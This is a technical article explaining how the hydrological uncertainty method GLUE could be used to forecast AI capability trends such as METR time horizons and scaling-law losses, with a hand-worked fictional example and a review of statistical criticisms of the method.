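# Generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) applied to forecasts of AI capabilities

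## What GLUE is and which AI trends it could be applied to

Generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) is a method for estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are. It comes from hydrology, the study of water on and under the land, where researchers use computer models to predict river flow from rainfall records. To use GLUE, a hydrologist runs such a model with many different settings, discards the settings that reproduce past flows badly, and forecasts with all the rest. The spread of those forecasts is the estimate of uncertainty. The procedure isn't specific to water, and people who extrapolate trends in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem that hydrologists built GLUE to handle.

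Several curves often fit the past data almost equally well but give different forecasts. For example, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes a measure of AI capability called the time horizon for leading AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR estimates that a system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four shapes of curve fitted METR's results about equally well. Steady exponential growth gave an average date of July 2032 for reaching a time horizon of 125 years. A curve that bends upwards gave December 2029, and a curve that levels off almost never reached that horizon. Publishing only one of the four forecasts would have hidden this uncertainty from readers.

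### Where the method came from

Part of GLUE predates its name and comes from work in the late 1970s by George Hornberger, Robert Spear and Peter Young on environmental systems that were too poorly understood for anyone to write down a single model with confidence. Young described their method in a chapter on "badly defined systems". The analyst gives each uncertain parameter (an adjustable number in the model) a range of possible values, draws values at random, runs the model, and repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst then sorts the runs by whether they show the behaviour under study. Young's example was a model of an economy, in which a run showed "stagflation" if it had high inflation, stagnation and high unemployment.

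The runs were sorted to find out which parameters mattered to the behaviour. A parameter mattered only if its values clearly differed between the two groups. Young also wrote that when a model has more parameters than the data can determine, the estimates "wander" among values that fit almost equally well, so the model always matches the record well while its parameters stay highly uncertain.

Keith Beven, a British hydrologist, began Monte Carlo experiments with river models around 1980 and kept finding good fits across wide ranges of the parameters. Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, based a forecasting method on this finding. They accepted that different parameter sets may be "equally likely as simulators of a catchment" (the land that drains into a given stretch of river), because models are limited and field observations contain errors. They ran 500 simulations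 for each storm, which then required a parallel computer with 80 nodes.

Hydrologists call this equifinality, meaning that many different parameter sets, or many different kinds of model, reproduce the same data acceptably well. *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* (Freer and Beven, 2001) suggests that equifinality may be endemic to models of complex environmental systems. The paper calls a model or parameter set "behavioural" if it fits acceptably, so that past data give no sufficient reason to reject it. Many are kept largely because the data contain errors. If rain gauges are off by 10%, a hydrologist has little reason to prefer a parameter set that matches the river's flow slightly better than another.

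In GLUE, the forecaster chooses one or more models and sets a plausible range for every parameter. A computer draws many parameter sets at random from those ranges and runs the model on past conditions with each set. Each run gets a score, called the likelihood measure, for how closely it matches the observations. The forecaster rejects every parameter set that scores below an acceptability threshold. The remaining fits, called behavioural, are all used to make predictions, with more weight given to those with higher scores. Their predictions for any future date form a band. The forecaster can report the band's full range, or a narrower range between two weighted quantiles that leaves out a stated share of the weight at the top and bottom.

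The "likelihood" in GLUE is a score that need not be a probability, unlike a formal likelihood, which is the probability of the data given a parameter set and an explicit statistical model of the errors. Critics have attacked the method for years for this looser definition. Freer and Beven answer that GLUE requires users to state their choices openly, so that others can dispute them.

The threshold makes it possible to reject every run of a model. The 1992 paper applied a model from Britain's Institute of Hydrology to the Gwy, a small catchment at Plynlimon in Wales. Two decades later, a review, *GLUE* (2014), reanalysed the same data with more runs and a wider choice of scores, and concluded that there were good reasons to reject the model for that data set. The review counts this as a positive result for research, because someone then has to find a better model or better data.

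The General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of tests for language models that also goes by the name GLUE, is unrelated.

### The quantities to forecast

A language model learns by predicting text, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Three quantities describe how much goes into that training. Model size, written N, is the number of adjustable internal weights in the language model. The number of training tokens, D, measures how much text the model learns from. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six times N times D. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would by this rule need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. (AI researchers call the weights "parameters" too. A language model has billions of weights, while the curves that forecasters fit to its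 performance have only a handful of parameters.)

This first stage, called pretraining, produces a model with a certain loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth, so a lower loss is better. Some researchers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

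Loss appeals to forecasters because it changes smoothly and developers can measure it early. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt limits based partly on loss and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such a scheme, a forecast of loss would also predict when a developer has to stop and check that it meets this condition.

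A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its training data or its training compute. The one that matters most here comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call it arguably the most popular form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the value the loss would approach if both the model and its training text grew without limit. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's finite size, N. A sets the scale of this extra loss, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. If α were 0.3, a model ten times larger would have half the extra loss. B and β play the same roles for the amount of training text, D. Researchers train a series of small and medium models, measure the loss of each, and adjust E, A, α, B and β until the formula comes close to the measurements.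 They then put in a much larger N and D to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet.

The formula contains no dates, so to forecast the loss in 2028, one must either predict N and D for that year or fit a curve directly to loss over time. The second approach became possible in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined line segments to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A straight line fitted to the points up to the end of 2025 would not have predicted the change.

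Loss measures how well a system predicts, but most people want to know what it can do, and benchmark scores come closer to measuring that. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and the score is usually the percentage a system solves. Since no score can pass 100%, any curve through the scores has to flatten, and the benchmark stops being informative once systems solve nearly all of it. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, observe that the combined number is harder to interpret.

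The time horizon uses human time as its unit, which avoids the ceiling of any single test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt timed tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. AI systems attempt the same tasks several times each. For each system, METR then fits an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success as a function of how long the task takes a human. The time horizon is the task length at which this probability is 50%. Nguyen and Fithian report a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4. The figure describes the difficulty of tasks, and a system may complete them much faster than a person would.

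Plotted on a logarithmic scale against the date on which each system came out, the time horizons of leading systems fall near a straight line:

log₂ H = a + bT

Here H is the time horizon in minutes and T is the release date, in years after a chosen starting date. The parameter a is the logarithm of the time horizon at the starting date, and b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR (2026), in a January update that enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, estimated a doubling time of 131 days for systems since 2023, which makes b about 2.8. METR does not use release dates to estimate the individual time horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so nothing in its method forces the points onto a line.

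Systems have since outgrown those tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set. It published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. A forecaster who joins the old and new results into one series therefore has to allow for the change in tasks.

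### How a river model differs from an AI trend

The parameters of a river model stand for physical things, such as how fast water passes through the soil or how rough a channel bed is, so field measurements can at least suggest which values are absurd. Researchers cannot measure α in this way. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe the parameter ranges that researchers customarily search when they fit the scaling law, including exponents anywhere from 0 to 2, as entirely heuristic. Researchers therefore have much less evidence for setting plausible ranges, the first step of GLUE, than they would with a river model.

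The records differ even more. An hourly river gauge produces 8,760 flow readings a year, and storms recur, so a hydrologist can tune a model on one storm and test it on another. A scaling law often rests on a few dozen training runs, and OpenAI's loss record has 13 points. METR's January update covered 14 systems, 11 of which were at the frontier when they came out. METR's estimate for each system is also uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gave a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. There has also been only one history of AI progress to learn from.

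A river model also has the advantage of taking rainfall as an input and conserving water, so some of its predictions follow from physics. The line for the time horizon has only the date as an input. Its slope, b, combines the effects of growth in spending, new training methods and the decisions of a few companies, and no law keeps it constant. Such a slope can change suddenly, as the break in OpenAI's loss record in early 2026 shows.

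The computation is easier for AI trends. Beven and Binley needed a parallel computer for 500 runs, whereas a laptop can quickly evaluate a formula with two or five parameters millions of times. A forecaster can therefore search the parameter ranges thoroughly and should rarely miss a behavioural fit. Collecting new data is slow and expensive. Another point on a scaling law requires another training run, and METR says that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks once a new system is available.

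The forecaster's decisions will therefore probably shape the band more than they do in hydrology, where a long record eliminates many bad candidates whatever ranges the hydrologist started from. With a dozen data points, a large share of the candidates may pass, so the width of the band will depend heavily on which curve shapes the forecaster admitted and where they set the threshold.

### Has anyone done this already?

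Preprint searches in late 2026 found no study that applies GLUE by name to forecasts of AI. They would not have covered everything, especially blog posts and industry reports, but if a precedent exists, it is not well known.

The closest work is by Mlodozeniec and Frei, who map the near-optimal set of a scaling law, also called a Rashomon set. This set contains every combination of parameter values whose fitting error is within a stated tolerance of the minimum. They compute the range of the set's predictions for larger models and find that it can become very wide. They take the idea from the statistician Leo Breiman and their search technique from numerical optimisation, so they seem to have developed an approach similar to GLUE independently.

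The two approaches still use different standards for an acceptable fit. A near-optimal set is defined relative to the best available fit, so it always contains at least one curve, even if the best fit is poor. A GLUE threshold can instead be based on the quality of the data, so a whole family of curves may fail, as the river model did on the Gwy data. Mlodozeniec and Frei also report the full range of predictions and give no fit more weight than another.

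Bayesian methods are the other close relative of GLUE. Like GLUE, they weight many candidate curves, but the weights come from a formal likelihood combined with a prior, which is how plausible each curve was before anyone looked at the data. The reanalysis that fitted four shapes to METR's results was Bayesian. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) claims to present the first Bayesian method for extrapolating scaling laws, and argues that a single best estimate is too risky a basis for deciding whether to spend more on training. A forecaster who chooses GLUE over these methods gives up the explicit model of errors and has to defend a score and a threshold instead.

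## Building a band step by step

To build a band, a forecaster must choose the observations, the curve shapes, the range for each parameter, the likelihood measure, the threshold, a way of searching for behavioural fits, the weights and the kind of band to report. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, lists most of these as conditions on which the prediction limits depend, and asks forecasters at least to make them explicit. Lancaster University's *Glossary* of uncertainty terms calls a written record of such choices a condition tree. Others can use it to audit the forecast.

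*The reliability of an 'off-the-shelf' conceptual rainfall runoff model* (Murphy, Fealy and colleagues, 2006) applies the whole procedure to Irish rivers, in preparation for a study of climate change. For the River Suir, the team gave each of four uncertain parameters a range and drew 100 parameter sets. They ran the model with each set over the years 1961 to 1990 and kept the 50 sets that scored above 0.7 on a common measure of fit. All 50 passed again on the following decade. Across these sets, the value of one soil parameter ranged from about 7 to 99, yet the scores for the first period all lay between 0.70 and 0.83.

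A forecaster of AI progress faces the same choices. The fictional example below is small enough to work by hand.

### The observations

Suppose the leading AI systems of five successive years had time horizons of about 2, 9, 30, 137 and 446 minutes. The base-2 logarithms of these figures are 1.0, 3.2, 4.9, 7.1 and 8.8, so an increase of one unit means the time horizon doubled. Let s be the year, counted from the middle year, so that s runs from −2 to 2.

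The first decision is whether to fit the minutes or their logarithms. In minutes, the last value accounts for 73% of the squared variation around the mean, so that one system would largely determine any fit. In logarithms, its share falls to 38%. A factor-of-two error also counts the same at 4 minutes as at 400 when fitting logarithms, which suits a quantity whose measurement errors are roughly proportional to its size.

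The forecaster also has to decide how far back the data should go and which systems to include. A longer record gives more data points but may include a period when the trend was different. Including systems that were never at the frontier also adds points, but those points don't measure the best available capability.

The forecaster will later need to know how accurate each observation is to decide how much misfit to tolerate. The points in this example lie within about 0.2 of a doubling of a straight line, which is much tidier than real data. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spans 2.1 doublings. Training losses look more precise, but in the records that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined, each one comes from a single training run with one random seed, so the records don't show how much the loss would change if someone repeated the run.

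### The curve shapes

The example uses two shapes, a straight line and a quadratic:

y = a + bs

y = a + bs + c(s² − 2)

Here y is the logarithm of the time horizon, a is its average level over the five years, and b is the number of doublings per year at the middle of the record. The parameter c bends the curve by changing the number of doublings per year by 2c every year, so progress speeds up if c is positive. Subtracting 2 from s² makes the arithmetic easier, because errors in the three parameters then add separately to the total squared error, and it does not change which curves are possible.

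A straight line is easy to explain and has few parameters, which is an advantage with five observations. But it assumes that the pace of progress won't change, and sampling more straight lines can't show what happens if it does. This is structural error, and the only protection against it at this stage is to admit more shapes. The quadratic allows the pace to change, but if c is negative, the curve eventually turns down, which would mean that the best available AI system gets worse. A forecaster who admits flexible shapes should therefore check what the accepted curves do in the future as well as how they fit the past.

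### The range for each parameter

In GLUE, as Beven describes it, forecasters usually draw values independently and uniformly within each parameter's range. This assumes little about the parameters, but Beven notes that the result depends on the scale. Drawing uniformly on an ordinary scale differs from drawing uniformly on a logarithmic one.

A "uniform distribution over the customary range" can mean that the forecaster draws either a parameter or its logarithm uniformly, and the two methods can give very different samples. For A, the parameter that scales the effect of model size in the scaling law, researchers customarily search values whose natural logarithm lies between 0 and 25, according to Mlodozeniec and Frei, which puts A between 1 and about 72 billion. When the forecaster draws the logarithm uniformly, 40% of the draws have an A below 22,000, compared with fewer than one in a million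 when the forecaster draws A itself uniformly.

Time horizons have a milder version of the same problem. If a forecaster allows between 0.5 and 4 doublings a year, drawing that rate uniformly gives a median of 2.25. The same limits are doubling times of three months and two years, and drawing the doubling time uniformly instead gives a median of about 0.9 doublings a year, with neither choice obviously neutral.

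In the example, a lies between 0 and 10, b between 0 and 4, and c between −0.5 and 0.5. These ranges are wide enough that none excludes an acceptable fit. Narrower ranges can determine the forecast without anyone noticing, as a later calculation shows.

### The likelihood measure and the threshold

Murphy and colleagues scored their fits by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which hydrologists have used since 1970. It compares the squared errors of a fit with those of the simplest possible prediction, the mean of the observations:

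efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares)

The total sum of squares is the sum of the squared differences between the observations and their mean. A perfect fit scores 1, a fit that does only as well as the mean scores 0, and a worse fit gets a negative score.

The mean is an easy benchmark to beat when a series has a strong pattern. *Do Nash values have value?* (Schaefli and Gupta, 2007) gives the example of three Alpine rivers whose flow follows the seasons. A detailed model of the rivers scored between 0.90 and 0.94, but predicting the average flow for each calendar day already scored between 0.72 and 0.84.

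The mean is an even weaker benchmark when the trend rises steeply. In the example, the total sum of squares is 38.1, so the threshold of 0.7 used for the River Suir would allow a squared error of 11.4. That is enough to admit straight lines with slopes from 0.9 to 3.0 doublings a year, or doubling times from more than thirteen months down to about four. Anyone who plotted the extreme lines against the five points would reject them at once, so a threshold taken from hydrology is much too lenient here.

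Schaefli and Gupta recommend replacing the mean with a benchmark that suits the case, and call the resulting score benchmark efficiency. A natural benchmark for the quadratic is the best straight line. The squared error is 0.075 for the best line and 0.057 for the best quadratic, so the quadratic has a benchmark efficiency of 0.24, meaning that it removes about a quarter of the line's error. This is weak evidence for a bend, since an extra parameter always removes some error. With the mean as the benchmark, the line scores 0.9980 and the quadratic 0.9985, which makes the difference hard to see.

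Other scores penalise large errors less. Researchers who fit scaling laws mostly use the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one odd training run doesn't dominate the fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei regard the best score for this purpose as an open question.

After choosing a score, the forecaster sets the threshold. The example uses efficiencies of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 to see what difference it makes.

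### Working out the band by hand

The best straight line has a = 5 and b = 1.95. The best quadratic has the same a and b, with c = −0.036, a very slight slowdown. For any other quadratic, the squared error is

0.057 + 5(a − 5)² + 10(b − 1.95)² + 14(c + 0.036)²

The numbers 5, 10 and 14 are the sums of the squares of 1, s and s² − 2 over the five years. For a straight line, the last term disappears and the first number becomes 0.075.

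An efficiency of 0.99 allows a squared error of 1% of 38.1, or 0.381. The best line already has a squared error of 0.075, so moving a and b away from their best values can add at most 0.306. For the quadratic, moving a, b and c can add at most 0.324.

Now take the forecast for four years after the last observation, where s = 6. The line predicts a + 6b, and its best estimate is 5 + 11.7 = 16.7. The quadratic predicts a + 6b + 34c, and its best estimate is 15.5. The task is to find how far each forecast can move before the fit fails the threshold. Because the forecast is a weighted sum of the parameters and the error is a sum of squares, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives the exact answer:

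half-width for the line = √(0.306 × (1²/5 + 6²/10)) = 1.1

half-width for the quadratic = √(0.324 × (1²/5 + 6²/10 + 34²/14)) = 5.3

The line's band therefore runs from 15.6 to 17.8 doublings, or about 840 to 3,700 hours of human work. The quadratic's band runs from 10.2 to 20.8 doublings, or about 20 to 30,000 hours, a factor of about 1,500.

Nearly all of the extra width comes from the term 34²/14, which is the effect of the bend. A small change in c moves the curve very little within the record, but it moves the forecast four years after the last observation by 34 times the change. One year after the last observation, the half-widths are only 0.6 for the line and 1.2 for the quadratic, so a forecaster who looked only at the near future might think the choice of shape unimportant.

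The table gives the results for all three thresholds, with ordinary 95% regression intervals for comparison.

| Rule | Straight line, doublings | Quadratic, doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of at least 0.99 | 16.7 ± 1.1 | 15.5 ± 5.3 |
| Efficiency of at least 0.995 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 15.5 ± 3.4 |
| Efficiency of at least 0.999 | no fit passes | no fit passes |
| 95% regression interval for the mean | 16.7 ± 1.0 | 15.5 ± 6.8 |

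At a threshold of 0.999, the allowed error is 0.038, which is smaller than the error of even the best quadratic. A forecaster could reject both shapes or conclude that the threshold is too strict for the precision of the data. The threshold is much more likely to be the problem here, because the curves miss the points by at most 0.2 of a doubling.

Setting every parameter to its own highest acceptable value would make the band too wide. At the 0.99 threshold, a can be as high as 5.25, b as high as 2.13 and c as high as 0.116, when the other two parameters are held at their best values. Using all three maximums together gives a forecast of 22.0, above the true edge of 20.8, and a curve with an efficiency of 0.973, which is below the threshold. GLUE keeps whole parameter sets for this reason. Beven points out that even a set made of the most common value of each parameter might not be behavioural.

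### How a parameter range can fix the answer

If the forecaster had limited c to between −0.05 and 0.05, the quadratic's band at the 0.99 threshold would run from 13.9 to 19.3, about half its former width. The band would narrow this much even though the limit seems generous, since it still lets the yearly number of doublings rise or fall by up to 0.1 every year. The limit on c causes all of the narrowing, because the data and the threshold are the same as before.

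A one-sided limit is worse. If the forecaster assumes that progress never slows (c can't be negative), the bottom of the band rises from 10.2 doublings (about 20 hours) to 15.6 (about 840 hours). A reader who sees only the finished band would probably mistake that lower edge for a finding from the data.

Restricting parameters is sometimes justified. The curve on the lower edge of the original band peaks a little over three years after the last observation and then declines, but the best available system should not get worse. Requiring that the curve never falls before the forecast date raises the lower edge only slightly, from 10.2 to 10.8. The forecaster can defend this restriction because it follows from what the time horizon of the leading system means.

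The forecaster should check whether any acceptable fits lie at the limits of their parameter ranges and, if so, either widen the range and repeat the calculation or explain why the limit is real. Mlodozeniec and Frei state that even their mathematically guaranteed bands hold only within the parameter ranges they declared, and they made those ranges at least as wide as the customary ones.

### Sampling and direct search

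Most curves are too hard to work out by hand this way, so the forecaster needs a computer to find the behavioural fits. The standard method in GLUE is random sampling, which is simple and produces one collection of accepted fits that gives forecasts for every future date. But sampling can miss fits at the edges of the acceptable range, or miss the acceptable fits altogether.

With the ranges chosen above and a threshold of 0.99, only about one quadratic in 1,400 passes. A forecaster who draws 1,000 has an almost even chance of finding none, and might wrongly conclude that no quadratic passes. With 100,000 draws, about 73 should pass, and the highest and lowest forecasts among them would typically each lie about 0.6 of a doubling inside the band's true edges. A million draws would reduce each gap to about 0.2.

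Acceptance can be far rarer than this. Beven recounts that the geophysicist Frank Press tested five million random models of the Earth's interior in 1968, and six passed all the tests. The software manual page *Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE)* gives a default limit of 100 runs and notes that the method can require 100,000 or more. In the example, someone who kept the default limit would find no acceptable quadratic 93% of the time.

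When a forecaster can run the model only a limited number of times, Latin hypercube sampling can spread the draws more evenly. It divides the range of each parameter into as many equally probable intervals as there are draws, takes one value from each interval, and combines the values of different parameters at random. Murphy and colleagues used it because they could not automate their river model, and they judged 100 draws sufficient because their results had stabilised by then. Beven likewise recommends adding samples and checking whether the predictions still change. The edges of the band can remain unstable after the middle has stabilised, because they depend on fewer parameter sets. With 50 accepted sets of equal weight, only two or three lie below the 5% quantile.

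A direct search looks for the edges of the band. The forecaster fixes the largest acceptable error, then uses an optimisation program to search for the parameter sets that give the highest and lowest forecasts within that limit. The hand calculation above was a direct search with an exact solution.

Christensen, Moore and Doherty (2006), in *Comparison of stochastic and regression based methods for quantification of predictive uncertainty*, tested this approach on simulated groundwater, where they knew the right answer. They predicted where a particle of water had entered an aquifer (water-bearing rock or soil) before it reached a well. The direct search needed between 222 and 469 model runs in each of five cases. Its 95% intervals contained the true entry point in 93.2% of 1,998 simulated aquifers.

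Christensen and colleagues compared it with a Monte Carlo method that generates a random aquifer and then adjusts it until it fits the observations. This took around half a million runs per case. Most of its intervals were narrower, one only 57% as wide, and one of the five missed the true answer. Christensen and colleagues say that five cases are too few to tell whether the narrower intervals are wrong. GLUE doesn't adjust its random draws, so the numbers of runs don't carry over directly. But the experiment supports the general point that finding two edges can take far less computation than building up a whole distribution.

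A faster variant assumes that the model's predictions are proportional to its parameters. In the same experiment, it needed only about 100 runs and did about as well, but it may not always be safe. *Evaluation of confidence intervals for a steady-state leaky aquifer model* (1999) found that departures from proportionality can affect the accuracy of such intervals. Scaling laws also depart from proportionality, because they have exponents that the forecaster must estimate.

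Direct search gives the edges for only one date, so the forecaster has to repeat it for each point on the band. It also doesn't show how the acceptable forecasts are distributed between the edges. An ordinary optimisation program can stop at a parameter set that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, which makes the reported band too narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei avoid this with a search that provably finds the edges. For a three-parameter curve, it took under a minute per edge, much less than mapping the whole near-optimal set, but for the five-parameter scaling law it exceeded their computing budget at the tolerances they needed.

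For AI trends, it is probably best to combine sampling with direct search. A forecaster can draw millions of parameter sets to see the whole distribution, then search directly from the most extreme accepted sets to find how much further the band extends.

### Weights and the kind of band

If the forecaster reports the full range, the weights make no difference, because every fit that passes counts equally towards the edges. The full range also stays the same whether the forecaster draws doublings per year or doubling times, provided that the limits match and the search finds the edges. These are advantages when the ranges and weights are hard to justify. However, the least plausible fits that pass determine the result. For example, both edges of the quadratic's band come from curves that only just pass.

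A weighted quantile range reduces their influence. If all accepted quadratics in the example have equal weight, cutting off 5% at each end narrows the band from ±5.3 to ±3.9 doublings.

Weighting each fit by its efficiency barely changes the 90% range, because the best quadratic scores 0.9985 and the worst acceptable one 0.99, so their weights differ by less than 1%. Weighting by the distance above the threshold instead gives the worst acceptable fit a weight of zero, and the range becomes ± 3.3. A formal likelihood separates good fits from poor ones much more sharply. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, with the variance estimated from the best line, a line at the threshold would have about 0.2% of the best line's weight.

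Quantiles also depend on how the forecaster combines different shapes. A straight line is a quadratic with c = 0, so adding a separate collection of lines cannot change the full range, but it does change the quantiles. If the lines together get half the total weight, and all fits of the same shape count equally, the 90% range for the pooled forecasts is 12.3 to 18.7 doublings, compared with 11.6 to 19.3 for quadratics alone. A forecaster who draws equal numbers of lines and quadratics and pools whatever passes would give the lines far more than half the weight, because a random line is much more likely to pass.

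Both kinds of band describe possible curves, but a future measurement will scatter around the true curve. Cooley and Vecchia (1987), in *Calculation of nonlinear confidence and prediction intervals for ground-water flow models*, found in a hypothetical example that including such random errors could considerably widen the interval. In the tidy record used here, including them widens the line's 95% regression interval only from ± 1.0 to ± 1.1. If the errors were as large as those in METR's estimates, a forecaster would have to include them before comparing the band with new results.

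### Why the threshold is not a probability

The last row of the table comes from ordinary regression, which assumes that the shape of the curve is right and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. It estimates that variance by dividing the squared error by the number of observations minus the number of parameters, a difference of three for the line and two for the quadratic. It then widens the interval because the variance is estimated from so few points.

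The 0.99 threshold gives a slightly wider interval than regression for the line (1.1 against 1.0) and a narrower one for the quadratic (5.3 against 6.8). It is equivalent to a 96% regression interval for the line and a 92% one for the quadratic. A threshold of 0.995 is equivalent to 88% and 84% intervals, respectively. Applying one threshold to both curves therefore tests both for closeness to the data, but does not give their bands the same chance of containing the truth.

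The mismatch grows with the amount of data. If each year had ten systems instead of one, all with the values given above, the allowed error would be ten times larger, but so would each curve's error. The same curves would therefore pass, and the GLUE bands would stay at ± 1.1 and ± 5.3. The regression intervals would shrink to about ± 0.2 for the line and ± 0.7 for the quadratic, because regression treats the 45 extra systems as independent evidence.

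*Appraisal of the Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE) Method* criticises GLUE more broadly on the same ground. It tests GLUE on a simple linear model of rainfall and river flow, for which regression gives exact results, and concludes that GLUE generally fails to produce intervals that agree with those from accepted methods. If the curve has the right shape and the errors are independent, the criticism is correct and regression is the better tool.

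Beven disputes that those conditions hold in practice. A formal likelihood computed over a long record puts almost all the weight near the best fit, even if very different parameter sets have errors nearly as small. Beven attributes this to the assumption that the best model is correct. Beven also accepts that GLUE's limits do not guarantee that a stated proportion of future observations will fall inside them. Ten AI systems released in one year share hardware, training methods and test tasks, so they are worth fewer than ten independent observations, but surely more than one. The regression interval is therefore too narrow, but a band that ignores the added systems entirely is also hard to justify.

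## Setting the acceptability threshold and weighting what passes

A regression interval follows from stated assumptions about the errors, but a GLUE threshold has to be justified some other way. When hydrologists run a model with thousands of parameter sets, the fit worsens gradually from the best set to plainly useless ones, so there is no natural cutoff. Beven admits that the threshold is hard to define objectively when the structural error is unknown, and calls the choice of criterion an open question. Forecasters have set the threshold in several ways, which can give very different uncertainty bands on the same data.

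### Rules based on a single score

The simplest rule is a fixed minimum score, such as the efficiency of 0.7 used for the River Suir. Hydrologists can justify such a score because they have fitted models to many rivers and know roughly what a usable model achieves. Nobody has comparable experience with AI trends, and even in hydrology the best achievable score varies between applications.

A fixed efficiency threshold also becomes more lenient as a trend gets longer, because efficiency measures errors against the total variation in the record. For a time horizon that doubles 1.95 times a year, an efficiency of 0.99 allows a typical miss of about 0.28 doublings over five yearly observations and 0.56 over ten. The same problem affects scaling laws, where adding very small models with high losses increases the total variation and so allows larger misses on the biggest models, which are closest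 to the forecast.

Another rule keeps the best X% of runs. Hornberger and colleagues kept the top 30% in a preliminary study in 1985, after finding no clear boundary between good and bad runs. This guarantees enough runs to analyse, which is reasonable when the aim is to find which parameters matter. But the rule is a poor basis for a forecast because the result depends on how many bad candidates the forecaster included. In the fictional example of five time horizons, keeping the best 1% of quadratics gives a band of ±12.7 doublings. If the forecaster doubles the range allowed for the bend, the band widens to ±15.9, because the extra draws are mostly bad and the top 1% then includes worse fits. The rule also always keeps some curves, even if they all fit badly.

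A forecaster can instead keep every fit whose error is within some percentage of the smallest, as Mlodozeniec and Frei do with a tolerance of 1% for scaling laws. The rule adapts to how noisy the data are, and there is a good case for keeping a fit that is almost as good as the best. But the same percentage corresponds to different confidence levels for different amounts of data. With 240 training runs and a five-parameter formula, a 1% tolerance on squared error corresponds roughly to an 87% regression interval. For the quadratic fitted to five time horizons, the same tolerance gives a band of ±0.2 doublings, whereas the 95% regression interval is ±6.8 doublings.

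A likelihood-ratio cut adjusts the acceptability threshold to the amount of data. The forecaster computes a formal likelihood for every fit and keeps the fits whose likelihood is at least a set fraction of the highest. Under standard large-sample theory, that fraction is about one seventh for a 95% interval on a single quantity. If the errors are independent and normal with unknown variance, the cut keeps fits whose squared error is up to 34% above the minimum with 13 observations, 3.9% with 100 and 0.4% with 1,000.

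This rule has the firmest theoretical basis, but it depends on the error model and on having enough data. It gives the quadratic a range of only ±2.4 doublings when applied to the five time horizons, about a third of the exact regression result. It might therefore suit a scaling law with hundreds of training runs better than a short record of leading AI systems.

Fenicia and co-authors (2010) tried to make GLUE less subjective by setting criteria that balance parameter uncertainty against prediction uncertainty, but someone still has to decide what the right balance is.

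### The statisticians' case against GLUE

In 2006 the statistician Pietro Mantovan and the hydrologist Ezio Todini called GLUE incoherent. In a coherent method, every new observation sharpens the estimate. GLUE's usual scores ignore the number of observations, so in the earlier example ten systems a year gave the same band as one. According to a conference abstract by Martina and Mantovan (2007), the 2006 paper showed that GLUE "is not capable of efficiently extracting information from the observations".

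GLUE weights can depend on whether the data are scored all at once or in batches. Suppose a forecaster weights each fit by the inverse of its error variance, a common choice in GLUE, and one fit's error variance is 5% larger than another's throughout the record. Scoring the whole record at once gives the better fit 1.05 times the other's weight. Splitting the record into ten batches and multiplying the weights gives it 1.63 times the other's weight. A formal likelihood gives the same ratio either way.

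In *Appraisal of the Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE) Method*, Jery Stedinger and colleagues make a related complaint about coverage, the share of future observations that fall inside an interval. Most GLUE studies compute intervals only for the average prediction, so readers shouldn't expect a 90% interval to contain 90% of new observations. If the likelihood measure doesn't reflect how the errors are distributed, they write, GLUE produces "arbitrary results without statistical validity". Their objection is to the informal measure; with a valid likelihood, they find, GLUE gives prediction intervals that agree with those from accepted methods.

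In 2011, the hydrologist Martyn Clark, with Dmitri Kavetski and Fabrizio Fenicia, doubted that GLUE tests models at all. A rejection method depends on how well it separates good hypotheses from bad ones, and GLUE does this by applying a subjective threshold to a subjective score. They argued that GLUE attributes every misfit to the parameters, which leaves the model's assumptions "hidden behind a cloak of unresolved data and model errors".

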